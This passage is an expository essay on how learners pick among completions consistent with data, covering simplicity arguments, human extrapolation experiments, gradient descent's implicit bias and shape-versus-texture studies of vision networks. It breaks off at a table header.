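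Someone who believes that nature really divides into kinds can accept this and still say that the green-sorters are right. This position is coherent for emeralds, but it is harder to apply to categories such as spam, whose boundaries people drew for their own purposes.

### Simplicity as an explanation of deep learning

These old arguments now bear on a dispute about why large neural networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues start from experiments that Chiyuan Zhang and others published in 2017. Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard collection of images with random ones and found that ordinary networks could fit the random labels almost perfectly. With the real labels, the same networks fit the training images and also did well on new ones. A class of networks that can fit random labels is not small in the sense learning theory needs, so a bound based on class size cannot explain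 why the networks did well on new images.

Many researchers have responded that training tends to select simple models from among those that fit the data perfectly. Some take "simple" to mean smooth, others to mean having parameter values that are small in a certain sense, and others to mean having low Kolmogorov complexity. Several of them call this tendency a form of Occam's razor.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the name "simplicity" hides a missing step in the argument. For classes of models, a theorem connects low capacity to a small generalisation gap, so calling low capacity "simplicity" is harmless because the theorem already supports the conclusion. They know of no comparable theorem for individual models. In that case, researchers identify a mathematical property, call it simplicity, and then rely on simplicity's good reputation to conclude that the property helps.

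As a possible exception, they consider bounds that apply to individual models and give useful numbers for real networks that compress well. However, these bounds depend on a prior, and they are tight only if the models that fit the data are short under that prior. Whether those models are short depends on the problem, and the mathematics does not guarantee it.

The missing step could be an assumption that simple patterns are common in the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this holds in full generality, and they point out that citing deep learning's success as evidence for it would reverse the explanation. They also discuss the idea that people make datasets simple when they decide what to record and how to classify it. The assumption could instead be limited to particular kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who attribute the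 success of networks on photographs to specific statistical regularities in such images, and by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the usual preference for simplicity suits image classification but not tables of data.

This criticism seems right about the label "Occam's razor", which makes a claim about particular kinds of data sound like a general principle of method, but it does not show that the claim is false. Researchers can measure which models training tends to produce and whether those models predict well on a given kind of data. An explanation limited to one kind of data may be enough for photographs, but success on photographs is weak evidence about a new kind of task.

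### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that absolute simplicity is no guide. They note that any prior favours short descriptions in some language, since one can design a code that gives short strings to whatever the prior makes probable. They replace simplicity with *accessibility*, which measures how short a pointer to something can be for a learner who already has certain information. The words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to identify the whole play for a person who knows it or knows where to find it, but anyone without such information needs the full text or a compressed version of it.

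Formally, they give Solomonoff's universal computer a store of background information q, which its programs can read. Let M_q(x) be the probability that a random program with access to q produces output beginning with x. If q contains the internet, a short program can find and run any software there. A learner with a better programming language can include it in q.

Their main theorem measures errors by *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability P to what actually happened pays log₂(1/P) bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. Write L(M_q, x) for the total loss of the ideal learner on the data x, and L(p, x) for the loss of a rival predictor with code p. Then

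L(M_q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ MI_q(p : x) + constant.

The left side is the *regret*, the amount by which the rival did better. MI_q(p : x) is the information the rival's code contains about the data beyond what q already contains. It equals the number of bits by which the ideal learner's loss on x would fall if p were added to its background. The constant depends only on the reference computer.

The proof compares the rival with an ideal learner that has both q and p. That learner can run p, so its loss is at most the rival's plus a constant. The original learner has only q, and its loss exceeds the ideal learner's by MI_q(p : x), by definition. Combining these two facts gives the bound.

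For example, suppose that the sixteen unseen outputs in the modulo-19 task are random. A learner that gives each possible output probability 1/19 loses about 68 bits on them. A rival with the sixteen answers written into its code loses nothing, but that code contains about 68 bits of information about them. A second theorem shows that a short program with access only to q cannot be relied on to produce such a rival. On average, the code it generates cannot contain much more information about x than the program's own length, even if the program uses random numbers.

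This improves on the bare appeal to simplicity because it gives a reason for the preference, which is that no rival the learner could have built would have done much better. But it only compares predictors, and does not guarantee that the ideal learner predicts well. It also does not answer Sterkenburg and colleagues' question of why the particular models that networks learn are good. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it remains to be seen how far real networks are biased towards short programs in general. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) also disputes that Solomonoff's method provides a foundation for Occam's razor or an ideal for machine learning to approach.

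The theorem is also weak for short datasets. A learner with no idea about f(0) loses 4.25 bits on it, so if the constant exceeds 4.25 bits, the bound is compatible with the learner knowing nothing about f(0). Ebtekar and colleagues argue that people share enough common knowledge to agree on a reference computer that keeps the constants small. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the constants are small enough for a single question. The theorem also doesn't apply when the learner must commit to one answer. If the loss is the number of mistakes, there are sequences on which the ideal learner is wrong every time, even though one of the two strategies "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" would be right at least half the time. These sequences are highly artificial, since constructing one requires knowing the ideal learner's predictions.

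Whether the ideal learner agrees with human judgement depends largely on what q contains. If q includes most of what people have written, the ideal learner has seen f(x) = x far more often than x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, and would presumably give f(0) = 0 a high probability. Accessibility then works much like Goodman's entrenchment, but is based on the written record instead of the history of a word. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking whether the ideal learner would make the same mistake with the same information. If it would, a better algorithm will not help, and designers should find out what else people know that leads them to look at the bird.

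The theorem does not determine which background a learner should have. Two learners with different backgrounds can complete the same data differently, and each has its own guarantee against the rivals accessible to it. If x consists of people's verdicts, the bound applies to predicting those verdicts, including any that are inconsistent or mistaken. Where people never give a verdict, there is no loss to measure. A background of human writing is most useful when people extrapolate in similar ways, because what some have written is then a guide to what others would accept.

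## How do people extrapolate, and do they agree?

Psychologists study extrapolation by showing people a few members of a category and asking what else belongs to it. When people know of one member, the probability they give to another candidate falls roughly exponentially as the candidate becomes less similar to that member. In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard explained this pattern by proposing that people do not know how far the category extends, so many different regions could be the right one. A candidate more similar to the known member lies in more of the regions that contain that member.

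The online textbook chapter *Generalization* uses the example of a hormone with levels from 1 to 100. One healthy patient has a level of 60, and the question is whether 70 is also healthy. Suppose the healthy levels form an unbroken interval and all intervals are equally likely beforehand. The lower end can be anything from 1 to 60 and the upper end anything from 60 to 100, so 60 × 41 = 2,460 intervals contain 60. Of these, 60 × 31 = 1,860 also contain 70, so the probability that 70 is healthy is 76%. For 90, it is 27%. The probability falls in a straight line as the level rises above 60, but with other priors over the interval's length it falls along a curve.

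The general version uses Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis h is a set of items that might make up the category, with a prior probability P(h). After someone sees the examples X, the probability of h is proportional to P(X | h) × P(h). The probability that a new item y belongs to the category is the total probability of the hypotheses that include y. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths used this rule to extend Shepard's analysis to several examples and to categories that are not intervals, as Navarro, Dry and Lee recount in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*.

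### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a short computer program that accepts some numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. He showed them one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepted, and they rated the probability that it would accept each of 30 others.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings declined gradually on either side of the examples and dropped below 0.5 about two or three steps beyond them.

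The four numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also all even, so the data do not rule out "even numbers". But if the program said yes to every even number, it would be a remarkable coincidence for four random examples all to be powers of two. Let |h| be the number of members of h. If each example is a random member of h, any particular one has probability 1/|h|, and n examples have probability

P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ,

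provided h contains them all. There are six powers of two in the range (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and fifty even numbers, so the examples favour "powers of two" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller hypotheses the *size principle*.

It also explains why people's ratings sharpen as examples accumulate. Suppose "powers of two" and "even numbers" were the only two hypotheses and equally probable beforehand. After 16 alone, the odds are 50 to 6 in favour of "powers of two", so 10 still has an 11% chance of belonging. After all four examples, its chance is about one in 4,800. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, no single hypothesis becomes so much more probable than the others. The interval from 16 to 23 has eight members and the one from 16 to 24 has nine, so the odds favour the first by only (9/8)⁴, or 1.6 to 1. Many overlapping intervals remain plausible, and averaging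 over them produces the gradual decline.

The size principle cannot explain why people choose "powers of two" over "powers of two except 32". The second hypothesis has five members instead of six, so it fits the four examples better by a factor of (6/5)⁴, or about 2. Leaving out 4 as well gives exactly the set of examples, {2, 8, 16, 64}, which fits about 5 times better than "powers of two". No other hypothesis can fit as well, because none that contains all the examples is smaller. The size principle alone would therefore always favour memorising the examples, and only the prior prevents this.

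The 5,083 hypotheses in Tenenbaum's model are all 5,050 possible intervals and 33 arithmetical hypotheses, such as odd numbers, squares and multiples of small numbers. "Powers of two except 32" is not among them, so its prior probability is zero. With half of the prior probability on the arithmetical hypotheses, the model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's average ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that used only the smallest consistent hypothesis accounted for 47%. These results are good evidence that people average over hypotheses and take their size into account. They are weaker evidence for the particular prior, which Tenenbaum chose partly because people find its hypotheses natural.

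### Assumed priors and measured priors

The list of hypotheses was partly based on data. Earlier studies had asked people how similar the digits 0 to 9 are, and clustering their answers had produced groups such as {2, 4, 8} and {3, 6, 9}, as well as runs of consecutive digits. Tenenbaum extended these two types of group to numbers up to 100 by analogy, and set the prior probabilities himself.

In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum built their hypotheses from people's judgements of how similar ten mammals are. A clustering program used these judgements to arrange the mammals in a tree. They still assumed a formula for the prior, which penalised hypotheses made up of several separate branches. They then asked 24 people how likely horses were to catch a disease that certain other animals had. People gave a lower probability after hearing of three chimps with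 the disease than after hearing of one. The size principle predicts this drop, because three sick chimps and no other sick animals would be a coincidence if the disease affected mammals generally. The effect was small, but it appeared for all five species that they tested in this way.

In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths describes ways to measure a prior more directly. One is to ask people for predictions from a single fact, so that their answers depend mostly on the prior. In a 2006 study, he and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a 60-year-old man will live, and found that their answers closely fitted the actual distribution of lifespans.

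Another method resembles the game of Chinese whispers. One person learns a relationship between two quantities from examples, then predicts some values, which become the next person's examples. If people share the same prior and each draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability given the examples, then over many steps the original data stop mattering, and each hypothesis appears in proportion to its prior probability. Griffiths and his colleagues ran 32 chains of nine people. By the end, 28 chains had settled on a straight line sloping upwards and the other four on one sloping downwards. The method doesn't require researchers to guess the form of the prior, but it depends on the assumption about how people choose hypotheses.

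*The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier work and reports that people in almost all experiments of this kind fall back on straight lines, especially the line with slope 1 that passes through zero. This preference helps to explain why f(x) = x is such a natural answer in the nineteen-number example. It also makes people's answers easy to predict on simple tasks, but less so when the data clearly don't lie on a line.

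### The Human Kernel

Wilson's team therefore tested people on functions that no simple formula describes. They showed Mechanical Turk participants plots of part of a function and asked them to extrapolate the rest.

A *kernel* is a function that gives, for any two inputs, how strongly a learner expects their outputs to vary together. In a *Gaussian process*, a standard probability model for functions, the kernel determines which functions are probable before the learner sees any data. If the expected link between outputs weakens slowly as the inputs get farther apart, smooth and slowly changing functions are probable. If the link weakens and then returns at regular intervals, repeating patterns are probable.

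The usual procedure is to fit a kernel to the data and use it to extrapolate. Wilson and colleagues worked backwards from the extrapolations. Given the data y that people saw and a candidate kernel k, a Gaussian process assigns a probability to each possible extrapolation. They looked for the kernel that maximises

p(y₁* | y, k) × p(y₂* | y, k) × … × p(y_W* | y, k),

where y₁* to y_W* are the extrapolations of W people. In a simulation with a known kernel, a single extrapolation was enough to recover only its rapid fluctuations, while several also revealed its long-range pattern. The calculation treats different people as repeated draws from one learner. The researchers concede that this isn't entirely correct, but they were mainly interested in the biases that people share.

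Ten participants extrapolated a series of functions that all combined a trend with a complicated pattern. As they saw more functions, they seemed to start expecting trends, and their predictions became more alike.

Forty other people extrapolated a sawtooth and a step function, which jump suddenly and are hard to model with standard kernels. The researchers instead estimated the kernels directly from how participants' answers at each pair of inputs varied together. A clustering program sorted the answers to the sawtooth into three groups. People in one group continued the teeth, and the kernel estimated from their answers produced new sawtooth patterns that looked reasonable. The researchers divided the answers to the step function themselves. They grouped together the people who took between 50 and 200 seconds and whose answers varied by no more than 3 units, and these answers looked like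 steps. The remaining answers swung rapidly up and down.

The exact number of groups means little, because it depended partly on the researchers' methods. The researchers also judged which answers were "reasonable", so their description of what people do already relied on a standard of correctness. Some of the rapid swings may come from participants who hurried or lost interest. Even so, many people saw the same short stretch of a simple pattern and continued it in different ways.

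Another experiment tested whether people prefer simple explanations. Participants saw five points and ranked seven curves that fitted them. There were four such datasets, with 50 rankings each. One curve was the function that had generated the points. Another came from the kernel that maximised the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a randomly drawn function would produce the observed points. Maximising it is a common way to trade off fit against complexity. The other five curves ranged from very smooth to very wiggly.

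The marginal-likelihood curve came first in 37% of the rankings. The true function and two smoother curves came first in 15 to 18% each, which together was more than the marginal-likelihood curve. The three wiggliest curves rarely came first. So people tended to prefer simpler curves, and did so more strongly than the statistical method, which ranked one of the two smoother curves last. They agreed more about which curves were bad than about which was best. Yet 43 of 50 participants said their first choice was likely to have generated the data and looked very similar to what they would have imagined.

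### Grid puzzles

Unlike the curve experiments, the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) have official answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to build the second grid for a new case. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people on Mechanical Turk to cover all 800 public puzzles, half from an easier set and half from a harder one. About eleven people tried each puzzle. They had three attempts and were told only whether each attempt was correct.

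| | Easier 400 puzzles | Harder 400 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Correct within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that everyone who tried them solved | 74 | 22 |
| Puzzles that nobody solved | 5 | 5 |

Two people who try the same puzzle both produce the official grid on their first attempt at least 36% of the time in the easier set (0.6 × 0.6) and at least 23% in the harder one. That is a lot of agreement given how many grids someone could draw, but far less than the near-unanimity on how to continue 1, 2, 4, 8. Many participants left early, especially with the harder puzzles. The share of harder puzzles solved within three attempts would be 55.9% if these participants had failed every puzzle they did not finish, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

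A person may produce a wrong grid because they accepted a different rule, found no rule, or found the right rule but coloured a square wrongly. About 70% of the wrong grids had the correct height and width, and on average these differed from the official solution in roughly a fifth of their squares. Around 6% of the wrong grids were copies of the test input, which the people who made them would probably not defend as solutions.

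People who failed a puzzle seem usually to have given different wrong answers rather than the same one. LeGris and colleagues divided the number of different wrong grids for each puzzle by the number of grids submitted, and found that this ratio was much higher for puzzles with low success rates (its correlation with success rate was −0.81 in the easier set and −0.88 in the harder one). Part of this is arithmetic, since a puzzle that nearly everyone solves has few wrong grids to count. But if most failures came from a single tempting alternative, hard puzzles would have many copies of one wrong grid and a low ratio.

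The gains on later attempts also suggest that many people could recognise the official rule after a false start. But participants did not judge grids made by others, so the experiment measures who can find an answer better than it measures who would accept it. People can also produce a correct grid using an unintended rule, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) separates producing the correct grid from using the intended rule when comparing people with language models on similar puzzles.

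### How the examples were chosen

The calculation that favours "powers of two" by 4,800 to 1 assumes that someone drew the examples from the category itself. Navarro and colleagues call this *strong sampling*. For example, a mango seller might pick out four good mangoes for a customer. In *weak sampling*, the examples are chosen without regard to the category, and the learner then finds out which of them belong to it, as when a buyer picks four mangoes at random and happens to like them all.

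Weak sampling removes the size principle, because every hypothesis that contains the examples now gives them the same probability. The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 would then favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by exactly 1 to 1, and the prior would have to do all the work. Navarro and colleagues also consider learners in between, who treat each example as strongly sampled with probability θ. If there are N possible items in total, a member of h then has probability

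(1 − θ)/N + θ/|h|.

In the number game with θ = 0.2, the probability of a given power of two is 0.041 under the hypothesis "powers of two" and 0.012 under "even numbers". Four such examples favour "powers of two" by about 140 to 1, which is still decisive but much weaker than 4,800 to 1.

In a test of what people assume, 22 students at the University of Adelaide made judgements about three quantities, such as the temperatures at which a bacterium survives. They saw a few suitable values and judged 24 others, then repeated the task twice with more examples. If people assume strong sampling, extra examples within the same range should make them more doubtful about values outside it. The students' doubt increased by only 2.3 percentage points on average.

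Individual students differed widely around that average. Some hardly narrowed their judgements, as with θ near 0, others narrowed them as much as θ = 1 predicts, and most fell in between. Two students gave almost the same answers about the bacterium after three examples because their different priors happened to offset their different values of θ (0.02 and 0.47). With more examples, their answers moved apart. Another two students both had θ = 1 but different priors, and more examples brought their answers closer together. More data will eventually bring any two learners with θ above 0 into agreement, but over the five or ten examples in a small task it can increase disagreement.

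It is less clear whether people adjust when told how the examples were chosen. In a second experiment, twenty participants imagined exploring a tropical country. Eight read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, which implies strong sampling, and twelve read that they had gathered fruit more or less at random. The story made no detectable difference to θ, but the groups were small and the hint was subtle. Navarro and colleagues point to a 2007 study by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum in which a more obvious difference in the sampling procedure had an effect.

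### Knowledge and culture

What people know about a subject affects both their hypotheses and their assumptions about how the examples were sampled. Someone who has never learned about powers of two cannot pick that rule in the number game. A doctor told that 60, 80, 10 and 30 are healthy hormone levels would not infer a rule of multiples of ten, and 47 would be a better guess than 100 for another healthy level.

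Navarro and colleagues illustrate the role of sampling with a drinker whose first four beers are between 4.5% and 4.6% alcohol. If these were independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be good evidence that beer is always about that strong. But two of the four were the same brand, a third was another lager, and all were Australian. A drinker who knows this will count them as perhaps one or two independent examples, and will be less surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%. An expert and a novice can therefore extrapolate differently from the same data without either making a mistake in reasoning.

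These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether extrapolation differs across cultures, because none compared cultures and the participants were mostly online workers and university students. Sanjana and Tenenbaum remark that people across cultures seem to sort living species into a hierarchy, which would lead them to similar guesses about which animals share a disease. There is less reason to expect similar guesses about categories that depend on local habits, such as "bowl".

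### What "the human judgement" can mean

When people disagree, anyone who wants a model to match "the human judgement" has to decide what that means. The majority answer works well for 1, 2, 4, 8, but the curve experiment had no majority, since the favourite came first in only 37% of the rankings. Averaging is worse because it can produce an answer that nobody accepts. If half of a group answers 15 and the other half 16, the average is 15.5.

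A second option is to keep the whole distribution of answers and ask a model to reproduce the share of people who give each one. This preserves real differences of opinion, but it also preserves mistakes, such as the copied ARC grids, and the shares depend on who took part. LeGris and colleagues caution that their averages describe what a paid internet worker will typically do at the pay rate offered.

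The third option is to judge a completion by what the task-setter intended, and this is what "intended completion" refers to. By this standard, every ARC puzzle has a correct grid, including the ten that nobody in the sample solved. The majority can also be wrong, as most first attempts were on many of the harder puzzles. Whether the task-setter's intention should be the standard is a separate question.

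If a task-setter has a definite rule in mind, other people's answers are useful evidence of whether the examples convey it. Nearly everyone continues 1, 2, 4, 8 in the same way, so four terms are enough to convey the rule. Five points on a curve were not enough to convey the function behind them, since most participants chose another curve over it. A task-setter may also have no definite rule in mind. Someone who plots five measurements and asks for a sensible curve might accept any of the smoother ones, so more than one completion would count as intended.

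## Which completion do trained neural networks choose?

A person who draws a curve through five points can reject curves that look odd, but a neural network's completion comes from a procedure called *gradient descent*. Developers first set the network's parameters, usually at random. Gradient descent then changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the training data fastest. Once the error is close to zero, the steps become too small to matter. Many parameter settings would fit the data equally well, so the completion depends on which one gradient descent reaches.

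Developers can influence the path with constraints, such as a penalty on large parameter values. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Chiyuan Zhang's team switched off three popular constraints and found that image classifiers did only slightly worse on new images. So most of the selection must come from the design of the network and from gradient descent. For linear models, we can work out exactly which parameter values gradient descent reaches.

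### Gradient descent on a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results, which we can write as f(x) = w·x. The list of weights w is its parameter setting. For training inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, the usual measure of error is

E(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and each step of gradient descent replaces w by

w − η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is a small positive step size.

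The expression in brackets is a single number, so each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of training inputs. Let w\* be the setting it reaches, and assume that w\* fits the data exactly. Any other setting that fits can be written as w\* + v. Both settings give the same outputs on the training data, so v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input. Since w\* is a weighted sum of those inputs, v·w\* = 0 as well. Therefore

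|w\* + v|² = |w\*|² + 2 v·w\* + |v|² = |w\*|² + |v|².

Here |w| is the *norm* of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Every other setting that fits has a larger norm, so gradient descent from zero selects the fit with the smallest norm.

Suppose a linear model has one training example, with shape and colour features (1, 1) and target 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all fit it. Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction (1, 1), so it stops at (0.5, 0.5). An object with the same shape but a different colour, with features (1, 0), then scores 0.5. Someone who meant the label to depend on shape would want a score of 1, and someone who meant colour would want 0.

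Recording the colour in units ten times finer changes the same example's features to (1, 10). Gradient descent moves along (1, 10) and stops at the weights (1/101, 10/101). Shape alone now scores 1/101, or about 0.01, while colour alone, with features (0, 10), scores 100/101, or about 0.99. The finer units make each step change the colour weight ten times as much as the shape weight, and make each unit of colour weight count ten times as much in the output. The choice of units determined the completion, even though the person who made it didn't mean it as a statement about the task.

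Practitioners often rescale features so that they all vary by about the same amount. This removes the arbitrary effect of the units of measurement, but it assumes that features with equal spread are equally relevant.

The result also depends on the starting weights. If the features are (1, 1) and the weights start at (0.6, 0), gradient descent adds 0.2 to each and stops at (0.8, 0.2). Starting at (0, 0.6) leads to (0.2, 0.8). In general, a linear model ends at the weights closest to its starting point that fit the data, because gradient descent never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Two runs from different random starts can therefore fit the same data but give different outputs for an object that has only the shape.

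### Do deep networks prefer simple functions?

This proof does not apply to deep networks, because their output depends on products of parameters from different layers. The common view that deep networks tend towards simple functions is based on other evidence. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reviews two main kinds.

One explanation concerns how much of the space of parameter settings each function takes up. Valle Pérez and collaborators found, in theory and in experiments, that randomly drawn settings are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. If training ends at a more or less random setting among those that fit the data, it will usually end at a simple function.

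A network with a single unit is small enough to check by hand. It takes two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, and outputs 1 if

w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour + b > 0,

and 0 otherwise. Let each of w₁, w₂ and b be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 settings. Twelve of them produce the function that is always 0, and four produce the function that is always 1. The other eleven settings produce eleven different functions. So the two constant functions, which are presumably the simplest, take up more than half of the space.

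But suppose the training data are an object with neither feature, labelled 0, and an object with both, labelled 1. Exactly four settings fit, one for each possible completion. One outputs 1 for the right shape, one for the right colour, one for either and one only for both together. The four completions therefore have equal shares of parameter space. This measure of preference also depends on the units. If we record colour as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, seven settings fit, and five of them follow colour alone.

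The other kind of evidence is the order in which networks learn. According to the same essay, several papers found that networks learn linear patterns before nonlinear ones, or instead of them. Andrew Saxe and Shagun Sodhani proposed that when a network can solve a problem in several ways, the solution it learns fastest tends to dominate. Patterns that many examples share have an advantage because each of those examples pushes the parameters in the same direction.

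Suppose the linear model is trained on ten photographs of cats, all with target 1. Each photograph has one feature that all ten share and one that is unique to it, both with the value 1. The model could memorise the data by giving each of the ten unique features a weight of 1. However, all ten examples increase the shared weight during training, while only one increases each unique weight. If all the weights start at zero, the shared weight is therefore always ten times as large as each unique one. Training ends when the shared weight and a unique weight add up to 1, which makes the shared weight 10/11. A new cat photograph with the shared feature therefore scores about 0.91.

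If one of the ten photographs has the wrong target, 0, the model still fits all ten exactly. The shared weight is then 9/11, and the mislabelled photograph's individual weight is −9/11, which cancels it. A new cat photograph still scores about 0.82. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*, because the memorised mistake mostly affects inputs close to the mislabelled one.

This helps explain how a network can memorise and still generalise, but not how it would find the feature people meant. If all ten photographs show both a cat and a sofa, the sofa is as widely shared as the cat.

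The evidence for a preference for simplicity also has more general limits. Gradient descent does not draw settings at random, so results about random settings apply to trained networks only if training behaves like random sampling. According to the essay, it is not always clear in complex cases which of two functions is simpler, since this can depend on the network's design and training objective. The essay also cites work by Harshay Shah and collaborators on cases where simpler functions do not generalise better, so a measured preference for simplicity would not by itself justify the network's choice of completion.

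Wilson and Izmailov (2020) showed in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that Gaussian processes, like neural networks, can fit images with random labels perfectly and still generalise when the labels are real. They argue that a good learner needs to be able to represent a wide range of functions, but should give high prior probability to those that suit the problem. For photographs, they recommend *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This design builds in a preference for functions suited to images, which is more specific than a preference for simple functions.

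### Shape against texture

Photographs of cats normally show both a cat's shape and the texture of its fur, so either feature can help a network fit the labels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which one networks use by making 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People and four convolutional networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The researchers told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

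Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%. These networks had learned from ImageNet, where shape is not essential. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on copies of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time, so the network's design did not fix its preference for texture.

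For several years, many researchers took these results to mean that convolutional networks rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In the conflict images, the texture often fills the background as well as the object, which gives the network more evidence for the texture's category. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

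Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one feature of ordinary photographs at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They removed texture by smoothing the image while preserving its edges, and damaged shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was removed, while twenty human participants kept 98%. With nine shuffled pieces, the network kept 83% and the participants 97%. With 36 pieces, the network kept 28% and the participants 76%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts.

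Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. To compare the two kinds of damage, they measured how well simple image statistics separate the categories. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

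1 − J(damaged) / J(clean),

which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before. They blurred photographs to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

However, something other than the matching may have reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with warping, and used a blur that damages edges more than the smoothing Burgert and colleagues used with people. At one fixed setting of each, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse under blurring than under warping.

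A third test changes the images and the scoring. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed about the texture in the original conflict images. Agreement was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also note that the ratio of shape answers to texture answers does not show how often a network recognises either. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

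Kim and colleagues built a new set of cleaner images, in which a shape or a texture appears on its own. They scored networks by how high the correct label ranked among all the labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. But a network that recognises shapes and textures equally well on their own could still follow texture whenever the two conflict. The new test better measures what a network can recognise, while the old one measures more directly which feature it follows in a conflict.

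This difference accounts for much of the dispute. Conflict images, shuffled photographs and isolated textures are different sets of unseen inputs, and a completion includes outputs for all of them. The same network can classify a cat with elephant skin by its texture and still need the outline of an ear to recognise an ordinary cat, so whether it "uses shape" depends on the inputs.

### Newer vision models

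Many recent vision models learn from captions or unlabelled images instead of category labels, and they tend to behave more like people on tests of shape. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came closest to people. It kept 76% of its accuracy on images cut into 36 shuffled pieces, the same share as people. Kim and colleagues tried versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and of DINOv2, which learned without labels. All of them favoured shape on their test.

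A stricter test uses pairs of images made from the same sixteen square patches, arranged, for example, to show a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. Because the patches are identical, a network cannot tell the two animals apart by the texture within them. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 trained networks on such pairs from nine categories and counted a pair as correct only if the network recognised both images. Guessing would get about 1% of pairs right. The best networks, which had learned from captions or without labels, came close to human performance.

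Training on repainted images greatly raised ResNet-50's preference for shape in the conflict test but made little or no difference to its score on these pairs. Following an outline in a conflict image and recognising how parts fit together are evidently separate abilities, although people use the word "shape" for both.

Scale alone did not produce human-like answers either. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested models on images of natural scenes whose elements together form an abstract shape. When explicitly asked to find the shape, GPT-4o named it in 15% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%. A much smaller ResNet-50 reached 36% after training on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved over time, roughly as an infant's vision does. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, so these figures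 are weak evidence about the systems in use in late 2026.

The order of those images mattered too. When Lu and colleagues used the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order, the network followed shape less often. Even for one network design, then, the same training photographs can lead to different completions depending on the order of those levels.

In other domains, the feature that networks rely on changes with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images and found that it depended heavily on colour. On aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture than in the other domains. Relying on texture is a shortcut only when people did not intend texture to matter, and here they may well want it to, because a person identifying farmland from above also goes by the pattern of the fields.

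### How far equally good models differ

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew wide attention to underspecification in 2020. Wilson and Izmailov give a reason to expect it in large networks, which have wide, connected regions of parameter settings with low training error. Different settings in those regions perform well but make different predictions on new inputs.

Several of the vision experiments include pairs of models with nearly equal scores on ordinary photographs. The last row of the table comes from *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, in which Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted one trained network to blurred photographs without using labels. The adjustment makes the network's predictions more confident, which lowers their entropy.

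| Models compared | Scores that hardly differ | Scores that differ |
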